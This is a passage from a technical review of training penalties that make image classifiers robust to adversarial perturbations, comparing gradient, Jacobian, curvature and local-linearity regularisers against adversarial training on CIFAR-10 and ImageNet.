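|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

Training with the penalty at λ = 1 took less than half as long as adversarial training, and the resulting accuracy under attack at 2/255 was within two points. At 8/255 it was 12.7 points lower than that of the network trained for that budget, though clean accuracy was seven points higher. Finlay and Oberman put the shortfall at about 5 per cent, which matches the comparison with the network trained at 2/255.

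These figures are far better than Lee and Chandrakasan's 12.8 per cent for a penalised network at half the larger budget. The penalty strength, the network and the attacks all differed, so it is hard to say why. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 also keeps 46 per cent accuracy at four times that budget, which is surprising. The attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, which would make the accuracies in every row of the table too high.

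Training a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on ImageNet with the penalty took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an undefended network. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five the network rates most likely. With λ = 1, it fell from 93.1 to 89.7 per cent on clean images. Under ℓ∞ attack, it rose from 9.8 to 47.2 per cent at 2/255, but only from 1.1 to 4.1 per cent at 8/255.

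For ℓ2 attacks, the penalty raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75 on ImageNet and from 0.12 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10. The better of the two adversarially trained networks reached 0.74 on CIFAR-10, but both were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network's clean accuracy was only 79.7 per cent.

### Signs of masking

Anyone who trains a model to have small gradients has to show that the gradients are not simply misleading the attack. On most images, PGD found a closer adversarial example than the other three methods, which suggests that the gradients were still useful. On a significant portion of images, one of the other methods did better, so using PGD alone would have somewhat overstated the model's robustness.

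The estimates of ω bear on Papernot and colleagues' worry about losses that are flat only very close to the training data. On CIFAR-10, the stronger ℓ2 penalty reduced ω(0.5) from 1.80 to 0.02, the same value as with adversarial training at 8/255. That would mean the loss is nearly linear over a distance of 0.5. However, the estimates come from sampled changes, which can easily miss the worst change that an attacker looks for.

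A third check, randomised smoothing, does not depend on finding adversarial examples. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, averages the network's answers, and certifies this averaged classifier. The network with the stronger ℓ2 penalty had a certified accuracy of 53 per cent at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 and 37 per cent at 0.5, compared with 10 and 8 per cent for the undefended network. The best method designed for smoothing reached 74 and 57 per cent. Gradient masking cannot produce a certificate, so this is good evidence of some real robustness, but it applies to the averaged classifier, not the plain network that the attacks targeted.

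### The claim to match adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman called their penalty competitive with adversarial training. Five years later, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cited that work among others and wrote that no earlier gradient penalty had shown competitive performance on ImageNet. Both statements can be true, because Finlay and Oberman based theirs on CIFAR-10. They had no adversarially trained network to compare with on ImageNet, since standard multi-step training would have taken too long.

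The attack budget explains part of the difference in tone. The penalty nearly matches adversarial training at 2/255 and falls well behind at 8/255. The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, for which Finlay and Oberman give no figure. The norm matters too. Their ImageNet networks were trained with an ℓ2 penalty but faced ℓ∞ attacks in the results above, which put the penalty at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did better under ℓ2 attacks, but the networks it beat were trained for ℓ∞. Top-5 scoring also makes their ImageNet figures look better beside later results, which count only the most likely class.

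But the weakness on ImageNet seems to come partly from the activation function, not just from measurement. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ReLU ResNet-50 with an ℓ1 penalty, using double backpropagation, and it kept only 6.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The same network with adversarial training kept 31.6 per cent. When they replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function, the penalised network reached 30.0 per cent. Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU throughout, so it probably limited their robustness too.

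### Penalising the whole Jacobian

The loss gradient is only one summary of how a network responds to its input. If z is the list of raw class scores, the Jacobian J has one row per class, and each row is the gradient of that class's score. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of these rows:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. When the network is confident and correct, p − y is almost zero, so the loss gradient can be tiny even if J is large. In the two-input example, multiplying the weights by 10 nearly removed the loss gradient but raised the length of the score's gradient from 5 to 50. A penalty on J therefore penalises sensitivity to the input even when high confidence makes the loss gradient small.

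The penalty adds up the squares of all the entries of J, which gives the square of its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connect this norm to the distance an attacker must travel. To first order, the shortest ℓ2 change that causes a mistake has length at least

(score of correct class − highest other score) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

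Cross-entropy increases the numerator and the penalty reduces the denominator. A network cannot improve this ratio by rescaling its scores, since that multiplies both by the same factor. But the formula has no term like ω for what happens away from the image, so it is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation.

Jakubovitz and Giryes first train a network normally and then continue training with the penalty. On MNIST this gave slightly better clean accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start. Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. They measured the ℓ2 norm of the change DeepFool needed as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm.

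| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST change needed | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
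| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The cross-Lipschitz penalty penalizes the difference between every pair of rows of J. It has 45 terms for ten classes and 499,500 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the Jacobian penalty has one term per class.

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the change DeepFool needed to fool the network, without reducing clean accuracy. It also did best under FGSM on both datasets. Under JSMA, which alters a few pixels at a time, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not use PGD or an attack adapted to the penalty. Their adversarial training was a weak baseline, since it barely changed the DeepFool result on CIFAR-10. The table is therefore better evidence for preferring the Jacobian penalty to the loss-gradient penalty than for preferring it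 to adversarial training.

### Estimating the Jacobian with a random projection

Computing ‖J‖_F exactly takes one backpropagation per class, or a thousand for each ImageNet image. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, need only one. They draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per class, and backpropagate the single number v·z to the pixels. The result is vᵀJ, a random mixture of the rows. If there are C classes, then

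‖J‖_F² = C · (average of ‖vᵀJ‖₂² over all directions of v)

so C·‖vᵀJ‖₂² for a single random v is right on average. For example, suppose that J has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its squared norm is 25. Depending on v, the estimate falls anywhere between 18 and 32, but it averages 25. Dániel Varga and colleagues had used the same estimator in 2017 to improve generalisation, without analysing how accurate it was.

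Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of one estimate, relative to the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). For ten classes, the standard deviation can reach 1.2 times the true value. But errors on different images partly cancel, so the standard deviation for a batch of 100 similar images falls to about 12 per cent of the true value. In their MNIST experiments, training with one projection gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. The penalty multiplied training time by about 1.3 on a small MNIST network and by about 2 on an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10.

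On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and clean accuracy from 76.8 to 75.4 per cent. The MNIST network withstood noise, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack better than networks with only weight decay or dropout (which switches off random units during training). It also did better than adversarial training, but that training used FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01 (about 2.6/255), while the PGD attack could change each value by up to 32/255.

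Results on larger problems were less clear. When Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the PGD results were mixed at high levels of damage. Preliminary ImageNet tests, with one training run per setting, showed more resistance to both attacks but no visible gain against noise. With the ResNets, the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on some images at any distance, which Athalye and colleagues consider a symptom of gradient masking. The attack may also have failed because Hoffman and colleagues had not tuned it carefully.

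### Layer-wise penalties and robots

Before the random-projection method, some researchers, including Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio in 2014, avoided computing the full Jacobian by penalising each layer's Jacobian separately. The full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and this product can be small even when some of its factors are large, so limiting every factor is more restrictive. Hoffman and colleagues cite later work reporting that the layer-wise version reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness.

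Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returns to the layer-wise approach for general training. The penalty is

(1/number of layers) · Σ over layers and units of φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

where zᵢ is the input to unit i, φ′ is the slope of its activation function there, and Wᵢ is the unit's row of weights. For a fully connected layer, the sum over units is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's Jacobian. The forward pass supplies everything in the formula, so computing the penalty takes no backpropagation to the pixels.

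Martnishn ran 960 experiments on small fully connected networks, covering six training methods, four activation functions and eight datasets. Average accuracy was 76.70 per cent with DREG, 76.36 with a loss-gradient penalty and 76.27 with no regularisation. DREG's leads over dropout and spectral normalisation were not statistically significant. The only artificial corruption was wrong training labels for MNIST and Gaussian noise in heart recordings. Martnishn ran no adversarial attack and warns against extending the results to adversarial changes.

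*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its "Jacobian penalty" is closer to a loss-gradient penalty, because it acts on the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. To save memory, the method computes this gradient with respect to the model's internal embeddings instead of the pixels, so the penalty does not directly limit how much a change in the pixels can alter those embeddings.

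Zhang and colleagues tested robots in simulation with shifted, rotated, recoloured and partly hidden camera images. The robots completed 82.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 80.8 per cent for RIPT-VLA, an earlier method that also uses reinforcement learning. With Gaussian noise added to the robots' movements, they completed 54.8 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for RIPT-VLA. The method also trains under noise and penalises abrupt changes in behaviour between updates, so the gradient penalty alone does not account for the gains. All the disturbances were random, so the tests don't measure how the robots would cope with an attacker who chose each change to the image.

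## Penalties on how fast the gradient changes

The penalties described so far limit how steep the loss or the class scores are at the training image. An attacker moves away from that image, and the gradient at the image can be a poor guide to how the loss or scores change further away.

The two-input logistic classifier shows one way this happens. Multiplying its weights by 100 makes them (300, −400) and raises the score of the example input from 1 to 100. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient is then about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, so by the first-order estimate an attacker can barely change the loss. But subtracting 0.15 from the first input and adding 0.15 to the second lowers the score by 45 + 60 = 105, to −5, which flips the label and raises the loss from almost zero to 5.0. The same change flips the label of the original classifier too. Even the second derivatives of the loss are practically zero at this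 input. The loss is flat almost up to the boundary and then climbs steeply, so a penalty can detect the problem only if it uses points some distance from the input.

Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves, causes trouble in less confident models too. Suppose that at distance r along the attacker's best direction, the loss has risen by g·r + ½νr², where g is the slope at the image and ν is the curvature. Suppose also that the model makes a mistake once the loss has risen by 1. The distance to the nearest mistake is then:

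| Slope at the image | Distance with ν = 0 | Distance with ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.44 |
| 0 | no mistake | 0.45 |

Without curvature, cutting the slope from 1 to 0.1 means the attacker must move the image ten times as far to cause a mistake. With a curvature of 10, the distance barely changes, because in every case the slope has grown to about 4.5 by the time the classifier makes the mistake. A penalty on the gradient at the original image cannot prevent this growth.

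### CURE

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) arrived at curvature by studying what adversarial training does to a network. They fine-tuned an ordinary 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, these eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along 3,072 perpendicular directions. A few were large in the original network, and fine-tuning made them much smaller.

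Fine-tuning also removed most of the advantage of many-step attacks. At 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0 per cent under FGSM but 0.2 per cent under PGD with 20 steps. The fine-tuned network's accuracy was 61.0 per cent under FGSM and 56.9 per cent under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already gives the attacker the right direction, so recomputing it helps little.

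They also proved a bound for a loss that is exactly quadratic. The shortest ℓ2 change that causes a mistake has length at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

where g is the gradient, ν is the largest eigenvalue and c is the rise in loss needed for a mistake. The distances in the table above come from this formula, which is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature.

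Low curvature might still be a side effect of adversarial training, not the reason it works. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature directly, a method they named CURE, for curvature regularisation. The penalty is

λ · ‖∇ₓL(x + h·z) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂², where z = sign(∇ₓL(x)) / ‖sign(∇ₓL(x))‖₂

The difference between the two gradients, divided by h, approximates the Hessian multiplied by z, so the Hessian's 9.4 million entries need not be computed. The distance h should not be too small, because the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and only a longer step crosses from one piece to another.

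Checking only the direction z is a good shortcut because the gradient tends to align with the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine between the two averaged 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 expected for two random directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for CURE's penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack. Their count leaves out the weight update, which must differentiate both gradients with respect to the weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two network passes per batch for ordinary training, five for a gradient penalty at one point, and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. By the same count, CURE needs about ten passes, because it uses gradients at two points. Much of the saving must therefore come from shorter training, since CURE fine-tunes an ordinary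 network for 20 epochs (passes through the data), while adversarial training usually starts from scratch.

These are the CIFAR-10 results under PGD with 20 steps at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training are those that Mądry and colleagues reported.

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
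| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4 per cent, against a published 33 per cent for adversarial training. So training for low curvature alone recovers most of the benefit of adversarial training, which is good evidence that curvature matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest the remaining gap may come from effects beyond the second order, or from poor choices of λ and h.

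The choice of h is hard to interpret. The paper sets it to 1.5 and gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. If h is on that scale, each pixel value moves by only 0.027, about 1/300 of the attacker's budget. If h is on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value moves by about 7/255, and the penalty covers nearly the whole budget.

They also looked for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the larger network's accuracy only from 41.4 to 41.1 per cent. SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, was less effective than PGD and left the network's accuracy at 44.5 per cent.

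CURE samples curvature at the training images, so it cannot guarantee that the curvature is low elsewhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead penalises a proven upper limit on the curvature of the whole network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, this limit is the sum of the layers' curvature limits, which is easy to compute. The aim is to enlarge certificates, which require a proven limit.

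### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the quantity that a first-order argument ignores, the gap between the true loss and its straight-line estimate:

gap(δ) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

Let γ be the largest gap for any δ within the budget. Any such δ then changes the loss by at most |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ. This γ resembles the ω in Finlay and Oberman's bound, but Qin and colleagues compute γ for each image during training.

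At a budget of 0.15, γ is 0.12 for the original two-input classifier and 5.0 for the version with weights 100 times as large. A penalty on γ would therefore strongly discourage the scaled classifier, even though its gradient at the input is almost zero.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a random δ within the budget.
2. Take a few gradient steps that change δ so as to widen the gap, projecting back into the budget as in PGD.
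3. Add λ·gap(δ) + μ·|δ·∇ₓL(x)| to the loss on the unaltered image.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Like adversarial training, this searches for a worst case, but it looks for the least linear point instead of the point with the highest loss. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore lies between a pure penalty and adversarial training. Its advantage is that a short search may be enough. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that γ was around 10 when the attack used one or two steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more. Under a strong attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had zero accuracy, while those trained with 4, 8 or 16 steps all reached about 46 per cent.

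On CIFAR-10, they compared LLR with their own versions of three other methods, including TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of predictions. All the networks used a smooth activation function and were attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Of the two attacks, the weaker takes 20 gradient-sign steps. The stronger, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

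| Training | Clean | Weaker attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training does best under the weaker attack and LLR under the stronger one. A larger LLR network reached 52.81 per cent under MultiTargeted. Both LLR networks took considerable computation to train, because the search took 10 steps for the smaller one and 15 for the larger.

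The large saving in training time was on ImageNet. A 152-layer network trained with two-step LLR had a clean accuracy of 72.7 per cent and a robust accuracy of 47.0 per cent at 4/255, compared with 69.2 and 39.7 per cent for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU cores. This is consistent with the number of passes per batch, which is about 11 for two-step LLR and 62 for 30-step adversarial training. The robust accuracies come from an untargeted attack on 1,000 images, since MultiTargeted would have had to try 999 wrong classes for each image. At 16/255, robust accuracy was about 6 per cent for both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

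Removing the term |δ·∇ₓL(x)| lowered robust accuracy from 47.0 to 41.3 per cent on ImageNet, but only from 51.1 to 49.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. A small slope is still useful, provided the loss is also close to linear.

Qin and colleagues also compared the methods with equally short searches. With two steps on CIFAR-10, LLR reached 44.5 per cent accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, and adversarial training reached 0 per cent. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) later got 48.4 per cent from two-step adversarial training by using a different learning-rate schedule, a suitable step size and a smaller network. They tested it against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts, which is not different enough from MultiTargeted to explain the 0 per cent result. LLR seems to make short searches more reliable, but its 44-point lead is partly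 due to a badly tuned baseline.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes the least compute when it uses FGSM, a single-step attack. It then needs four network passes per batch, compared with 22 for ten-step PGD. FGSM training often works for a while and then fails abruptly, which Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent.

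A change in the shape of the loss causes the collapse. FGSM finds the worst permitted change to an image if the gradient is the same throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how close the gradient is to constant. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The FGSM step then led to harmless points, so training on them no longer taught the network to resist attack.

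Even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in the same way at 10/255. One of its filters had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise, so that small random changes switched many ReLU units on. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

Two findings fit the view that the loss becomes more curved first and robustness collapses as a result. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few abnormal training examples, on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it, appear before the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights many times within each epoch and found that the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction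 fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed.

Pan also examined why training does not repair the damage. Along a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent, while robust accuracy fell by about three-quarters. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust average.

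Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. They thought it worked by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a simpler explanation. The random start shortens the total change on average, and a straight-line estimate is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well, with a robust accuracy of 45.4 per cent compared with 45.6 for random starts. Neither method solves the problem for large budgets. Random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

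### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to FGSM training that keeps the alignment high:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random change drawn uniformly from within the ℓ∞ budget. If the gradients at the two points have nearly the same direction, they mostly agree in sign, and many small steps lead to about the same place as one large step. So FGSM remains close to the worst case, and training on it continues to work.

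GradAlign's penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. In a logistic classifier every gradient is a multiple of the weights, so the cosine is always 1, and GradAlign would not penalise the version with weights multiplied by 100. The penalty involves no search, but the robustness comes from the FGSM examples, so GradAlign is best thought of as a way to stabilise adversarial training.

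The penalty needs double backpropagation at two points, so FGSM training takes about three times as long, or about 12 passes per batch. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained without early stopping, under PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. Each network was tested at the budget it was trained with.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
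| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, two-step PGD is slightly more robust than GradAlign and needs only about six passes. GradAlign is worth the extra computation at 16/255, where two-step PGD also collapsed in some runs. On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign prevented the collapse but reached 42.1 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 47.3 for two-step PGD and 52.1 for ten-step PGD. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, so GradAlign gave no benefit.

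Other penalties can also prevent the collapse. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added them to FGSM training at 8/255, the squared gradient norm gave 46.7 per cent and CURE's penalty 47.3 per cent, almost as good as GradAlign. At 16/255, CURE's penalty gave 25.4 per cent, while the gradient-norm penalty averaged 13.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 11, which suggests that some of its runs collapsed. We would expect this if the collapse comes from changes in the gradient rather than from its size.

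### Results under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released CURE and LLR models, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran it on their own GradAlign models. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Model | Search for a worst case in training | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | None | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, WideResNet | None | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| FGSM with GradAlign, ResNet-18 | One step | 47.58% | 44.54% |
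| LLR, WideResNet | 15 steps | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Several steps | 47.04% | 44.04% |

AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of CURE and GradAlign by about three points, the same as for standard adversarial training, so its results give no sign that either relied on masked gradients. The LLR model was the only one of 49 non-random defences whose reported accuracy AutoAttack failed to lower, and the two results were within three test images of each other. Qin and colleagues had already tested the model with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

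GradAlign did less well at its larger budget of 16/255, where AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 28.9 to 20.6 per cent, a loss of more than a quarter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe this as the same tendency as at 8/255, but the drop is much larger and comes at the budget where GradAlign is most useful.

Among CURE, GradAlign and LLR, the methods that search more during training have higher robust accuracy. CURE, the only pure penalty, is the least robust. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size.

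### Cheaper successors

Later researchers have mostly tried to keep the benefit of these penalties without computing second derivatives. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds the LLR gap to one-step training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradients in GradAlign with the raw class scores, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found they could drop the alignment term and just add noise to the images.

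Pan's 2026 paper allows a comparison of such methods using results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which trains them all under one protocol. The accuracies below are under AutoAttack at 8/255. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are sets of small images with 100 and 200 classes, respectively.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| ELLE (local linearity) | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
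| N-FGSM (noise) | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

GradAlign still works but is no longer among the best fast methods, and N-FGSM, which adds noise, does about as well. ELLE, a 2024 method based on local linearity, had a standard deviation of 25 points on CIFAR-10, so some of its runs probably collapsed. A method that penalises the abnormal examples described above had the same problem on Tiny-ImageNet, averaging 8.7 per cent with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points.

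GradAlign's results also depend on λ. *SORA* (2026) uses GradAlign as a baseline and fixes λ at 0.2 for every dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but 2.0 for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 2.5 for SVHN at 8/255. They chose these values on the test sets, which may slightly inflate their results.

Another approach changes the attack rather than the loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses the size of the gradient to adapt the norm of the single attack step, which adds only about 2 per cent to the computation needed for FGSM training. With a noisy start and a term that keeps predictions consistent, the method reached 49.62 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

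Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, apply smoothing only to the most vulnerable training images. They start from the same expansion of the loss into a slope and a curvature term, but note that adversarial training can lower the average loss by making some images more robust while leaving others vulnerable. In one adversarially trained network, an attack with a third of the budget fooled the network on about 5 per cent of the training images, while about half withstood an attack with twice the budget. They penalised the squared difference between the class scores of the clean and attacked versions for only the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. Robustness on test images improved, but clean accuracy fell somewhat.

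Pan's method uses a similar difference between scores, which is a finite-difference estimate of the slope in the attack's direction. Measuring the difference from the attack's random starting point, instead of from the clean image, flattened only the direction the attack used and destroyed the robustness.

Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed even with the clean image as the starting point. Pan therefore added a guard that resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, and a run took about half as long as multi-step adversarial training. Pan notes that, with only four runs, this result is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53 per cent.

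## The gradient penalty on an ImageNet vision transformer

CURE and LLR both improved on the plain gradient penalty by measuring how the gradient or the loss changes away from the training image. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain version, penalising the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at unaltered images only. Their network came within five percentage points of a leading adversarially trained network on ImageNet. The penalty was almost the same as earlier ones, but they applied it to a newer kind of network, the vision transformer.

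### The objective and the network

The training objective is

λ₁ · L(x) + λ₂ · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁, with λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 1.2

Here ε is the attacker's budget of 4/255. ImageNet code usually divides pixel values by their standard deviation, σ = 0.225, so a change of 4/255 in the pixels becomes a change of about 0.07 in the network's input.

Before it is multiplied by λ₂, the second term is a first-order estimate of how much an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss. If both weights were 1, the objective would be a first-order estimate of the loss after an attack, which adversarial training tries to minimise. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the loss, as if the attacker had a budget of 6/255. This makes some allowance for the true loss rising faster than the linear estimate.

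The network was Swin-B, the "base" size of the Swin Transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using the other patches. Swin compares patches only within small windows, which shift from layer to layer. Its activation functions are smooth, unlike ReLU.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a Swin-B already trained normally on ImageNet. This cut training from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one week on eight V100 graphics cards. They took most other settings from Liu and colleagues' 2023 recipe for adversarially trained transformers. The comparison network used the same starting point and recipe but was trained on images attacked with three PGD steps at 4/255.

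### Results at different budgets

These are the accuracies on ImageNet, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a budget of 4/255, the penalty gives 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and slightly better clean accuracy, with 63 per cent of the computation per batch. Its robust accuracy is 4.54 points lower at this budget, 1.18 points lower at 2/255 and 0.42 points lower at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gaps at 2/255 and 1/255 might be wider if the adversarially trained network had trained at those budgets.

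They also tested both networks with 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255. The accuracy gap widened as the budget grew but stayed below 10 points, and both accuracies eventually approached zero. Below 12/255, the penalised network remained about a hundred times more accurate than random guessing (0.1% on ImageNet).

A heavier penalty makes the network slightly more robust. Raising λ₂ to 1.4 and lowering λ₁ to 0.6 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48 per cent, the highest of any weights tested, and reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2 per cent. This network was the original one trained for another 30 epochs, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

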